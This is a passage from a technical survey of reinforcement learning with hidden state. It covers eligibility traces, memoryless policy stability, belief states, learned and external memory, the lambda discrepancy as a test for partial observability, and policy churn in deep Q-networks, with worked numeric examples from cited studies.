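| 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |

As λ rises, the estimates for the two earlier observations approach their true values of 1.8 and 0. The shared entry stays at 1 for every λ because it averages the values of two hidden states, weighted by how often the learner reaches each. If a new policy made the first observation three times as common as the second, the shared entry would move to 1.5 for every λ.

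Longer returns therefore leave the policy-dependent weighting in place, and that weighting is the only source of difficulty in the two-state switching problem. For a learner that takes A 90% of the time, ordinary Sarsa values B above A by 1.6. With full returns the gap widens to 3.04, because B also moves the world to state *a*, where the learner's usual choice of A then succeeds, so an ε-greedy learner still switches. The same weighting causes the failure in Perkins's second counterexample, which holds for every λ.

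Longer returns are also noisier, since they include more of the random events that follow an action, but they can still improve performance in practice. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 16-step with one-step returns in a deep-learning agent for Atari games. Switching to one-step returns cut the agent's score from 2.79 to 1.05, a larger drop than from any other change in the comparison. The paper attributes the difference to bootstrapping bias, but the test doesn't separate bias caused by hidden state from other kinds.

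### Loch and Singh's four problems

By the mid-1990s, many researchers had concluded that Q-learning and Sarsa were useless when state was hidden. Loch and Singh objected that the theory behind this view covered only methods without traces, and only the worst case. They ran Sarsa(0.9) on four problems from earlier papers, reducing exploration from 20% to zero over the first 200,000 steps.

| Problem | Memoryless policy found by Sarsa(0.9) | Comparison |
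|---|---|---|
| Sutton's grid world | 416 steps in total | Best memoryless policy: 416 |
| Office with 89 states | Reaches the goal in 77% of trials | Planners with belief states: 45% and 59% |
| Maze of 11 squares | 0.024 reward per step | Best memoryless policy: 0.024 |
| Shuttle between two space stations | 1.02 reward per step | Best memoryless policy: 1.02 |

Sutton's grid world is the 9-by-6 grid in which the robot senses only the eight squares around it. It has about $10^{18}$ deterministic memoryless policies, and Littman had already found the best one with a computationally intensive search that was guaranteed to find it. In the maze and the shuttle problem, Loch and Singh confirmed the optimum by evaluating every memoryless policy. The office has too many policies to evaluate them all, so nobody knows whether 77% is the best possible.

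Longer returns are useful only if a good memoryless policy exists. In the shuttle problem, the best such policy earned 1.02, while planners with belief states earned about 1.81. When Loch and Singh gave Sarsa(0.9) the last two observations as well as the current one, it earned 1.80.

They think traces help by connecting an action to later evidence. The hidden states behind an observation pull its estimate in different directions, but the conflict may disappear a few steps later, when the learner reaches an unambiguous observation. This suggested to them that each problem has a minimum λ, below which the trace is too short to reach that evidence. Values of λ between 0.8 and 0.975 worked best, which surprised them because Singh and colleagues had recommended full returns.

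Loch then measured how long the trace has to be by cutting it off after a fixed number of steps (*The effect of eligibility traces on finding optimal memoryless policies*). Updating only the current pair and the one before it was enough to find the best known memoryless policy in all four problems. With one-step updates, the learner in Sutton's grid world reached the goal only from squares within seven steps of it, and in the office it succeeded in 51% of trials.

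Loch tried and failed to design a problem that needed returns longer than two steps. Pendrith and McGarity had already published a way to construct one. If one uninformative step separates the two choices in their problem, a two-step return from the first choice ends in the value estimate for the second. That estimate is the same for both first actions. Adding enough uninformative steps defeats a return of any fixed length.

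### A hundred runs in Sutton's grid world

Loch and Singh reported how good the learned policies were, but not how often learning failed or whether the policies remained stable. Crook and Hayes examined both by running each of four algorithms 100 times in Sutton's grid world, for a million steps per run. Exploration again fell from 20% to zero over the first 200,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps, they paused the run to test the greedy policy from every starting square, and counted it as successful if it always reached the goal in under 1,000 steps.

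| Algorithm | Best memoryless policy (416 steps) | Other successful policy | Fails from some start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 0 | 64 | 36 |
| Q-learning | 0 | 81 | 19 |
| Sarsa(0.9) | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Watkins's Q(0.9) | 48 | 22 | 30 |

Watkins's Q(λ) is Q-learning with eligibility traces. When every square looked different to the learner, all four algorithms found the optimal policy within about 50,000 steps, so the failures come from aliasing.

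Traces clearly improved the best outcomes. Neither one-step method found the 416-step policy in any run. Successful policies averaged 457 steps with one-step Sarsa and 487 with one-step Q-learning. But traces didn't make success more common than with one-step Q-learning, which failed in 19 runs, compared with 20 for Sarsa(0.9) and 30 for Q(0.9).

Crook and Hayes also counted how many runs had switched between success and failure since the previous test. For the one-step methods, the number never exceeded three out of 100. Sarsa(0.9) switched more at first and then settled to a fairly low level, but Q(0.9) kept switching. On average, 11.6 of its runs were moving into or out of the group of successful but suboptimal policies, while its 416-step policies were about as stable as those of Sarsa(0.9). The two methods also handled repeated visits differently, with replacing traces in Sarsa(0.9)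 and accumulating traces in Q(0.9), so the comparison doesn't identify what caused the extra switching.

The stability of the one-step methods depended on the end of exploration, although it looks like evidence against the theory. Crook and Hayes showed this in the corridor where positions 2 and 5 look the same. Steven Whitehead had claimed that one-step Q-learning could not learn the optimal policy there, but once exploration had stopped, just over 65 of 100 runs held that policy and kept it. When Crook and Hayes fixed ε at 0.01, the number of optimal runs rose and fell for the whole million steps. With λ = 0.9 and fading exploration, every run was optimal at the first test. They tried constant exploration only with Q-learning, so the experiment doesn't show how stable the trace methods would be under it.

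The length of the trace mattered surprisingly little in Sutton's grid world. Crook and Hayes tried values of λ down to 0.001, and the learner reached a similar average number of steps with each, although with the smallest it took 800,000 steps to do so. This fits Perkins's first problem, where a λ of about 0.04 is enough to correct the ranking. In Gözel's control problem, however, where the unseen force persists for many steps, the loss hardly shrank until λ exceeded 0.95.

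### When the best memoryless policy is stable

Experiments can't establish whether a learner that keeps exploring will stay with the best memoryless policy once it finds it. In *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains* (1998), Pendrith and McGarity prove that full, undiscounted returns guarantee stability.

They treated each observation as a player in a game. Each player chooses only the action to take at its own observation, and all the players share one payoff, the total reward. Their "learning equilibrium" is in effect a ratifiable policy.

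Consider two policies, π and π′, that differ only at observation *x*. Episodes that never reach *x* are unaffected, and so is everything that happens before the first visit to *x* in the others. The difference between the policies' expected total rewards is therefore

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = P(x)\,\big[V^{\pi'}(x) - V^{\pi}(x)\big],$$

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that an episode reaches *x* and *V*(*x*) is the average return from the first visit onwards. If π is the best memoryless policy, the left side can't be positive. No other action at *x* can then have a higher average return, so the player at *x* has no reason to change.

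This argument fails for any λ below 1 because the learner bootstraps. In their counterexample, episodes start equally often at observation A or B. At A, the learner can stop and take a fixed reward or continue to C. From B it always continues to C. The reward at C is 1 if the episode started at A and 0 if it started at B, so continuing from A is always worth 1. But if the learner always continues, the entry for C is only 0.5, and at λ = 0.9 the estimate for continuing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the reward for stopping is 0.97, the learner stops. It then reaches C mostly from B, so the entry for C falls towards 0, which lowers the estimate for continuing further. The damage is limited in this problem because that estimate is never more than 1 − λ too low.

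With discounting, the argument fails even for full returns. Suppose episodes again start equally often at A or B and end with a choice at D, but the route from A is one step longer. The rewards at D depend on where the episode started.

| Action at D | Reward after starting at A | Reward after starting at B | Average measured from D | Average measured from the start, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
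| 0 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.025 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

Action 1 gives the better policy, but a learner that measures returns from D prefers action 0.

As Perkins's second problem showed, the guarantee can also fail when an observation recurs within an episode.

### Perkins's action values

Perkins's redefined action value closes the gaps left by discounting and recurring observations. Let $t_x$ be the time of the first visit to *x*. Perkins defined the value of action *a* at *x* as

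$$Q^\pi(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_x} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

averaged over episodes that reach *x* while the learner follows π everywhere else and takes *a* at every visit to *x*. The discount $\gamma^t$ counts from the start of the episode, so in the last example the two actions at D have values of 0.875 and 0.9, and the learner chooses correctly.

With this definition, the equation holds for any discount factor and for observations that recur:

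$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = P(x)\,\big[Q^\pi(x,a) - Q^\pi(x,\pi(x))\big].$$

The stable deterministic policies are exactly the locally optimal ones, because an action looks better than the current one if and only if adopting it would improve the policy. Perkins's result rules out other stable policies, which Pendrith and McGarity's does not.

To estimate these values, the learner has to choose how to explore at the start of each episode. It either follows its current policy throughout or departs from it at one observation, taking the same alternative action whenever that observation occurs. It updates only the entry it set out to test. This avoids a problem with ε-greedy choice, where exploration at one observation distorts the estimates at others. The values still depend on what the policy does at other observations, so the guarantee covers only local optima.

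In Perkins's test on the 11-square maze, the exits gave rewards of +1 and −1, and each step gave a reward of −0.04. He ran the algorithm 100 times with each of three kinds of policy.

| The policy uses | Possible policies | Episodes until every run had settled | Value of the final policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 256 | 4,551 | 0.243 in all runs |
| Current and previous observation | 4.2 million | 3,608,635 | 0.622 in 75 runs, 0.304 in 25 |
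| Current observation and a two-state memory | 16.8 million | Some still switching after 10 million | 0.119 to 0.622 in the runs at local optima |

The runs that kept flipping moved among two or three nearly equal policies. One of these was typically locally optimal, but telling two nearly equal averages apart takes a huge number of noisy episodes. Average performance was close to its final level after about 10,000 episodes. The spread of final values hurt performance more than the flipping did, since a quarter of the runs with one past observation settled on a policy with half the value of the one the other runs found.

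The later version, in Perkins (2002), is called Monte Carlo Exploring Starts for POMDPs. Some special cases of it provably converge to a local optimum, and others reach an approximate local optimum with high probability after a finite number of episodes. Like the earlier version, it considers only deterministic policies, so neither can find the random policy that is best in Perkins's second counterexample.

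Crook later combined traces with the same kind of exploration, which he called consistent exploration in his 2006 thesis. The learner tests an action by behaving as if it had already adopted it. On a large set of problems, his algorithm found policies that reach the goal more reliably than Sarsa(λ) did. However, the best memoryless policy may again be unstable if λ or γ is below 1, and the learner may never settle while it continues to explore.

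### Comparing two values of λ to detect hidden state

When the learner observes the full state and follows a fixed policy, every λ leads to the same values. With hidden state, different λs can lead to different values, and Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, use this difference as a test. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the gap between two tables of action values for the same policy:

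$$\Lambda = \big\lVert Q_\pi^{\lambda_1} - Q_\pi^{\lambda_2} \big\rVert.$$

A learner can estimate this quantity from experience by taking the root mean square difference over the observations and actions it encounters. This doesn't require knowing what the hidden states are, or even how many there are.

For a learner in the switching problem that takes A 90% of the time, the values are as follows.

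| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.56 | −6.70 | 0.14 |
| B | −4.96 | −3.66 | 1.30 |

The discrepancy is 0.43 when weighted by how often the learner takes each action. The value of the observation is −6.4 for both λs, so a test that compared only observation values would not detect the hidden state.

Allen and colleagues proved that if any policy produces a discrepancy in a given problem, almost every policy does. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy picked at random has no chance of being one, but learning doesn't pick policies at random. In the switching problem, the only exception is the even split, where all four values are 0, and a softmax learner can settle there. A small change in policy restores the discrepancy, but at 51% A the differences are only about 0.02, which noise in the estimates could easily hide.

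In a few problems the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Allen and colleagues describe a task where the learner sees two colours in turn, then must go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. Each colour alone gives no information about the right choice, so every observation has an expected return of zero at any λ. Adding one bit of memory with random update rules almost always exposes the hidden state, though it would make no difference in a true MDP.

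The theory also assumes that both tables have converged. While a policy is still changing, two estimates can differ because one lags behind the other, so a discrepancy measured during an oscillation is weaker evidence of hidden state.

The discrepancy can also serve as a training signal. Allen and colleagues trained a recurrent network using PPO with two value estimates, one with λ near 0 and one near 1, and penalised the difference between them. The network can reduce this penalty by keeping in memory whatever information makes the two estimates agree. They tested it on four large problems, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, with 30 runs on each. In all four, the network trained with the penalty learned faster and ended with higher rewards than the same network trained without it. In the largest version of RockSample, where a robot collects valuable rocks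 using unreliable sensors, the agents without the penalty quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that, while the agent with the penalty did. Adding the second value estimate without the penalty never gave the best results in their search over settings, so the improvement doesn't come merely from a larger network.

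## Belief states and memory

Longer returns improve the learner's estimates, but the learner still can't tell which hidden state it is in when it chooses an action. Memory can remove that ambiguity. Ideally, the learner remembers the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given all its observations and actions so far.

### Updating a belief

Suppose a learner has belief *b*, takes action *a* and then observes *o*. Its new belief is

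$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s')\,\sum_s p(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum uses the old belief to predict the next state. The factor $P(o \mid s')$ then shifts probability towards the states that often produce *o*. The denominator is the overall probability of observing *o*, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A machine-repair problem from Kara and Yüksel has convenient numbers for an example. If nobody repairs it, a working machine breaks down with probability 10% at each step, and a broken one stays broken. A sensor reports whether the machine works, but it is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose the learner is 90% confident that the machine works, leaves it alone, and gets the reading "broken". Before the reading, the probability that the machine still works was 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Afterwards it is

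$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.81}{0.3 \times 0.81 + 0.7 \times 0.19} \approx 0.65.$$

If the learner leaves the machine alone again and gets a second "broken", the probability falls to 37%. A memoryless learner receives the same observation both times, so it has to respond in the same way.

### Why the values stop depending on behaviour

A belief contains everything the history reveals about the present state. It therefore fixes the expected reward of each action and the odds of each next observation, and the update formula turns that observation into the next belief. This means the POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, with the Bellman equation

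$$q_*(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,\max_{a'} q_*(b',a').$$

The equation resembles the limit that Singh and colleagues derived for Q-learning with hidden state. Their weights came from the occupancy distribution and so change with the policy, while the weights here, *b*(*s*), do not.

The policy has no effect on *b*(*s*) because the learner's choices cancel out of Bayes' rule. The probability of a history is the product of the world's probabilities for states and observations and the learner's probabilities for its actions. The learner can't see the hidden state, so its action probabilities are the same for every hidden state consistent with a given history. Kara and Yüksel point out in their 2024 tutorial, *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, that this works only if the history includes the learner's actions. An observer who saw only the observations,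 like the memoryless learner in the switching problem, would also need to know the policy.

A new policy still changes how often each belief arises, as it does with states in an ordinary MDP, but it doesn't change $q_*(b,a)$. With finitely many states, actions and observations, some deterministic policy is optimal at every belief. That policy is ratifiable, so a learner with accurate values can keep following it without having to mix actions in precise proportions.

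### The switching problem with one remembered action

In the two-state switching problem, the last action identifies the hidden state, so the learner only has to remember that action. A learner that uses its last action as an observation keeps four estimates, which converge to the following values at γ = 0.9.

| Last action | Hidden state now | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *b* | 8 | 10 |
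| B | *a* | 10 | 8 |

A learner that acts correctly at this step and every later one earns +1 each time, for a discounted return of 10. If it acts wrongly now and correctly from then on, its return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

A learner that takes A 90% of the time and one that takes it 10% of the time both converge to this table. Without memory, their estimates ranked the two actions in opposite orders. With memory, the greedy policy alternates between A and B, and further learning does not change it. It also recovers from an exploratory mistake on the next step, whereas a policy that alternates by following a clock would make a second mistake before recovering.

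### What beliefs cost

Computing a belief requires the probabilities of all transitions and observations. As Seyedsalehi and colleagues note, a learner in an unknown environment doesn't have them. It could try to estimate them, but it would first need some specification of the hidden states.

Even with only two hidden states, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1. The convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning requires the learner to visit every table entry infinitely often, and Kara and Yüksel point out that this is impossible when there are uncountably many beliefs.

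Even with a perfect model, finding the best policy can take too long. The machine-repair problem has only two actions and two readings, but after ten steps there are about a million possible histories, which can each lead to a different belief. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard. Most computer scientists believe this is harder in the worst case than finding the best deterministic memoryless policy, which is NP-hard.

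### Finite windows

The simplest substitute for a belief is a window of the last *N* actions and the observations around them. Q-learning with a window converges if the behaviour policy is fixed, and Kara and Yüksel also bound how much reward the resulting policy loses.

The exact belief combines the contents of the window with a prediction of the hidden state at the start of the window, based on everything that came before. The learner keeps only the contents. In effect, it replaces the prediction for every window with the long-run distribution of hidden states under its exploration policy. The loss depends on how much this wrong starting point still matters after *N* updates.

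In engineering, the process that updates a belief is called a filter. A filter is stable if the starting belief eventually stops mattering. If two observers begin with different beliefs about the machine and then receive the same readings and actions, their beliefs converge when the filter is stable. The starting belief must not rule out any possible state, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

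Beliefs can merge for two reasons. The world may mix its states so thoroughly that the past loses its relevance, or the observations may be informative enough to correct the error. Kara and Yüksel's explicit bound relies on mixing:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{4\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^N, \qquad \alpha = (1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_O),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. To find $\delta_T$, take two hidden states and one action, and measure the overlap between the two distributions of the next state. The smallest overlap over all pairs of states and all actions is $\delta_T$. The smallest overlap between two states' distributions of sensor readings is $\delta_O$. If α is below 1, the bound shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

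In one version of the machine-repair problem, an unrepaired machine is broken at the next step with probability 90% if it is broken now and 40% if it works now. These two next-state distributions overlap by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the overlap is the same when someone repairs the machine. The sensor is right 70% of the time, so the distributions of its readings for a broken and a working machine overlap by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. This gives α = (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 0.6) = 0.7. The largest cost is 4 and the discount factor γ is 0.8, so the loss is at most $400 \times 0.7^N$.

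No policy can lose more than 20 in this problem, so the bound is informative only when *N* is at least 9. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires *N* = 17, and there are about 34 billion different windows of that length. Kara and Yüksel note that the experience needed to learn accurate values also grows exponentially with the window's length.

But the bound is very conservative. In two other versions of the problem, α exceeded 1, so the bound gave no guarantee, yet the loss still fell as the window grew. The formula also doesn't reflect the benefit of good sensors. A perfect sensor would reveal the state immediately, but it would raise α to 1 in the example above.

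A stable filter limits how far a change in behaviour can move the learner's estimates. The exploration policy affects the values they converge to only through the assumed starting point, whose influence fades as the window length *N* grows. With a long enough window, a change in behaviour can therefore reverse the ranking of two actions only if their values are close. The theorem assumes fixed behaviour, so it doesn't establish that a learner which adapts its policy will settle.

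When the filter isn't stable, a window can fail completely. This happens in Sinha and colleagues' corridor, where the correct turn at the end depends on the signal at the start, no matter how long ago that signal left the window.

### Recurrent networks and approximate information states

A recurrent network avoids the fixed cut-off because it can in principle carry the corridor's signal over any distance. The convergence proof by Seyedsalehi and colleagues assumes that the rule for updating the memory is given. In practice, that rule changes throughout training, and so does the meaning of each memory value.

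To measure how good a memory is, they use the approximate information state, a concept that Subramanian and colleagues proposed in 2022. Unlike an exact information state, an approximate one may be wrong by up to ε about the expected reward and by up to δ about the distribution of its own next value. The policy learned from it then loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\big[\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\rho\big],$$

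where ρ is the spread between the largest and smallest learned values, if δ is the largest error in the probability of any event. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and both errors are 0.01. The spread is at most 10, so the loss is at most 20 × (0.01 + 0.09) = 2, out of a maximum return of 10. Most of that comes from δ, because a small error about the next memory value affects all later rewards.

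Both errors are worst cases over all possible histories. In the switching problem, a learner without memory has only one memory value, so it always predicts that value correctly and δ is 0. But if it takes A 90% of the time, it expects −0.8 from A even when the history shows that A will earn +1. So ε is 1.8 and the bound is 36, although no policy can lose more than 20. Once the learner remembers its last action, both errors are zero after the first step.

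The bound suggests training a memory to make good predictions. Seyedsalehi and colleagues tested this on 22 MiniGrid environments, small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The baseline, a recurrent form of deep Q-learning called R2D2, trained its memory on errors in its value estimates. The variant trained its memory on errors in predicting rewards and observations instead. Each agent ran for 4 million steps with five random seeds.

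The baseline did slightly better in the simpler environments but failed to learn in seven of the others, where the variant did learn. The variant's returns typically began to rise only after its prediction error had fallen. Its advantage may come from a more frequent training signal rather than from better handling of hidden state. Rewards are rare in MiniGrid, so value errors provide little signal for training the memory until the agent first reaches a goal, whereas prediction errors provide one at every step.

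### Memory that the learner controls

A learner can also decide what to remember. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave a learner a memory bit that it could set or clear with extra actions. The bit was part of the learner's next observation, so a memoryless policy over observations and bits could use information from the past.

Peshkin and colleagues' main test was a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot sense whether it is loaded. One bit of memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit when it unloads, drives towards the loading point while the bit is set, clears the bit on arrival, and drives back. In 50 runs of 1,000 trials each, most runs of Sarsa(1) and of a policy-search method called VAPS(1) reached the optimal trip of nine steps and stayed there. Occasionally a run reached nine steps and then got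 worse. The researchers thought a learning rate that fell more steeply would probably prevent this.

VAPS(1) began to outperform Sarsa(1) when the researchers added a second loading point and a penalty for using the wrong one. VAPS(1) consistently came close to the best policy, but Sarsa(1) did not. An exploring cart sometimes picks up the wrong load even when its policy is good, and Sarsa(1) then attributes the penalty equally to every action on the trip. VAPS(1) adjusts each action according to how much more often the cart took it than expected, so it attributes most of the penalty to the unusual choice.

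The meaning of a bit that the learner writes depends on the learner's current policy, whereas the contents of a window always mean the same thing. If the cart sets the bit at random, the bit carries no information about the load. Whenever the learner changes how it writes the bit, it also changes which hidden states the bit corresponds to, and therefore the values it uses to decide what to write.

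### Shortcuts through memory

*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can bring oscillation back even when the memory is large enough. In the paper's recall task, every observation is the same and an episode lasts three steps. The learner gets a reward of 1 for taking actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and 0 otherwise. Its memory has one slot, where it can save its current action.

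The best policy saves each action in memory and uses it to choose the next one, taking action 2 when memory holds 1 and action 3 when it holds 2. While the learner follows this policy, taking action 3 with 2 in memory has a value of 1. But the learner can get 2 into memory one step sooner by opening with action 2 and saving it. At γ = 0.9, one-step bootstrapping assigns this opening a value of 0.9 and the correct one 0.81, so the learner switches to opening with action 2 and receives no reward.

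The error is the same as in Perkins's first problem, where both routes led to one shared entry and the shorter route looked better. Here the entry is shared because the memory can't distinguish a learner that has taken actions 1 and 2 from one that has taken only action 2. When Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the greedy policy every 10,000 steps, Q-learning kept switching between the optimal policy and one that earned zero. Q-learning was even less stable with two freely writable bits, which allow more of these shortcuts.

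Writable bits cause particular trouble because the learner can record things that never happened. In another task, an agent has to reach a cookie, but until it presses a button, a force pulls it down 90% of the time when it tries to move up. One bit is enough to record whether the force is off. The agent usually does well when the bit is set to "off", so it learns to value writing "off" even when it hasn't pressed the button. Neither tabular Q-learning nor an actor-critic method with five-step returns could reliably solve the task with this bit.

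Toro Icarte and colleagues fixed this by restricting what the agent could write to memory. The agent chooses whether to save its current observation, but it can't save anything it hasn't observed. Longer returns and larger memories also helped, since both make shortcuts less damaging.

### When nothing seems worth remembering

Even with exact values, a learner may not discover what to store. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved this with a task in which the learner chooses twice from four actions and the observations are again identical. The best sequence is action 0 followed by action 2. The table gives the rewards for the two second actions that matter most.

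| First action | Reward if action 2 follows | Reward if action 3 follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Average | −2.375 | 0.5625 |

Action 2 is a good second choice only when the learner's memory shows that it took action 0 first. At the start of training, the learner writes to its memory at random, so the memory contains no information about the first action. Action 2 then has an average reward of −2.375 as a second choice, and the learner moves towards action 3. Once it always finishes with action 3, remembering whether it began with action 0 doesn't increase its reward, so it never learns to record that. It settles on action 1 followed by action 3, which earns 0.75.

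The proof uses an idealised version of Jaakkola and colleagues' method, with exact values. If this version starts from a uniformly random policy and breaks ties by a particular rule, it ends at this policy however many bits of memory the learner has, even though two bits are enough to represent the best policy.

The design of the memory also matters for deep networks. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained PPO agents 30 times with each of several kinds of memory. In two MiniGrid tasks that require remembering, agents that chose which observations to save reached good policies in every run, while about half the runs with an LSTM, a common recurrent network, ended with poor policies. In hallway navigation tasks, the LSTM agents did no better than random, while agents with six slots for saved observations solved the tasks. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of aliased values, because an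 LSTM is also harder to train in other ways.

One way to break the deadlock is to reward the agent directly for remembering. Demir lets the agent save observations and adds a penalty that is smaller when its memory holds rare ones. With one memory slot and the penalty at full strength, the penalty per step is 1 for an empty memory, 0.5 for an observation that makes up half of the agent's experience, and 0.01 for one that makes up 1%. This gives the agent a reason to store unusual observations before its value estimates reflect their usefulness. The method works only if the rare observations are the informative ones. The penalty also depends on the agent's behaviour, because the agent measures rarity by counting its own observations.

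### Measuring the benefit of memory

Benchmark scores can mislead readers about whether an agent uses memory to overcome hidden state. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined a popular set of tasks in which simulated robots receive only their positions or only their velocities. Across 30 random seeds, recurrent agents with this partial input outperformed memoryless agents with the full state more often than not. The memoryless agents already had all the relevant information, so the recurrent network must have helped for some reason other than recovering hidden state.

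Settings unrelated to memory also had large effects. In a maze task, increasing the number of parallel copies of the environment from 64 to 256 generally improved performance over five seeds, although total experience stayed the same. In a walking task, widening the network from 32 units to 64 and then 256 consistently improved performance, but with diminishing gains. A new memory method could therefore appear to beat an old one only because its designers ran it with a wider network.

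Tao and colleagues propose testing each task before using it to compare memory methods. They call a task memory-improvable if an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, when everything else is roughly equal. In their 5-by-5 version of Battleship, the least informed agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A second agent gets a grid of all its past hits and misses, and a third also gets the positions of the ships. A learner with a good memory should be able to match the second agent. The third agent's performance is an upper limit that memory alone may never reach.

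Their benchmark suite, POBAX, contains only tasks that pass this test, including navigation, visual control and games. A gap between informed and uninformed agents shows that memory could help, but an agent may still fail to use it, as Gözel's PPO agents with stacked observations did. When comparing methods, Tao and colleagues recommend fixing the network width and number of parallel environments for each task, but tuning settings such as the learning rate separately for each method.

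## Telling hidden-state oscillation from other instability in deep networks

Deep networks trained on partial observations often have erratic learning curves, but an erratic curve alone is not enough evidence to blame hidden state. Deep value-based learners also keep changing their preferred actions when they observe nearly everything that matters. For example, Gopalan and Thoppe's three DQN-style runs ended in three different ways although the learner saw the full state.

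### Policy churn

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often one training update changes a network's highest-valued action. It compared the network with a copy from one update earlier and counted the inputs, drawn from the replay buffer, on which their highest-valued actions differed.

Across 15 Atari games, each update changed the preferred action in an average of about 9% of states for Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimation of values, and about 6% for a variant of R2D2. On six levels of DM-Lab, a set of 3D environments, the figure for R2D2 was about 20%. A full Double DQN run has about ten million updates, so the preferred action in an average state changes roughly a million times. Few practitioners expected such frequent changes. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them how many updates it takes to change the preferred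 action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

Many of the changes don't improve the policy. In Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed at each update after the score had levelled off. Churn can still be useful, because a learner whose policy keeps changing tries more actions. In many games, Double DQN learned well without any random exploration after the first 2% of training. Performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn from its behaviour by letting a rarely updated copy of the network choose the actions.

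Schaul and colleagues suggest that the rate is higher in DM-Lab because an agent there can undo most actions at the next step, so many choices hardly matter. Hidden state is another possible explanation, since the agent has only a first-person view, but R2D2 has a memory, which makes this less likely.

### Why hidden state is not the main cause of churn

Hidden-state oscillation works through changes in the mix of hidden states in the training data, and in Double DQN that mix changes far too slowly to explain churn. The replay buffer holds a million transitions, and only four new ones enter between updates.

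Schaul and colleagues also tested the role of behaviour. In five games, they trained Double DQN for 50 million frames, then kept training the network on data generated by a frozen copy of its policy. The churn stayed high, so changing behaviour isn't necessary for it. Churn was similar when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with full returns, so moving targets aren't necessary either. It fell sharply when they froze all but the network's last layer, which made the learner linear.

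Near-ties between action values contribute to instability, and they can make the preferred action switch rapidly even in a table with no hidden state. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, their estimates start at 0 and 0.5, and the learner updates them in turn with a step size of 0.1, starting with the lower one. The estimates become 1 and 0.5, then 1 and 1.45, then 1.9 and 1.45. Each update changes which action has the higher estimate. Schaul and colleagues found that a method that widens the gaps between action values substantially reduced churn in Atari. In Catch, a small game in which the learner sees both the ball and the paddle, churn late in training was concentrated in states where several actions were equally good.

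They argue that churn requires both a network in which every update can affect every input and a noisy learning process. They doubt that policy oscillation is responsible, because their networks should be large enough to represent the values accurately and larger networks generally churned more. Catch was a partial exception, where widening the network reduced churn for one of two learners. Their argument counts against oscillation caused by too coarse a value function, but it doesn't address state missing from the observations, since a network of any size must give the same output for identical inputs. The frozen-behaviour test is stronger evidence, though it covers only games in which the screen shows most of what matters.

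Hidden state could still contribute to churn by adding noise. If the same input sometimes leads to +1 and sometimes to −1, random batches push its value estimate up or down even when the behaviour policy never changes.

### How one update disturbs other inputs

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe how churn spreads. Suppose the network trains on state *s* and action *a*, where its error is δ. For small steps, the estimate for some other pair, $(\bar s,\bar a)$, changes by about

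$$\alpha\,\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^\top\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\;\delta.$$

The product of the two gradients measures how much the two estimates depend on the same parameters. In an ordinary table, it is zero for different entries. In an aliased table, two hidden states share an entry, so updating the estimate for one changes the other by the same amount. Aliasing is in this sense the extreme case of generalisation between inputs, but a network can learn to separate inputs that are merely similar, whereas it cannot separate hidden states that give it identical inputs.

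Changes in values and policies then reinforce each other. An update shifts value estimates for inputs outside the batch, which changes the preferred actions there or the direction of the critic's updates to the actor. The new actions enter later training targets and bias the next update, which causes further unintended changes. Hidden-state oscillation also involves both values and policies, but this cycle doesn't need any change in the data.

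Tang and Berseth's remedy penalises changes in the network's outputs on a second random batch. It clearly improved Double DQN's scores on a set of simplified Atari games. The gains were large for wide PPO networks. At four times the usual width, average return rose from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid. The remedy also raised most scores in offline learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset. Because the policy can't affect that data, the offline gains can't come from stopping hidden-state oscillation.

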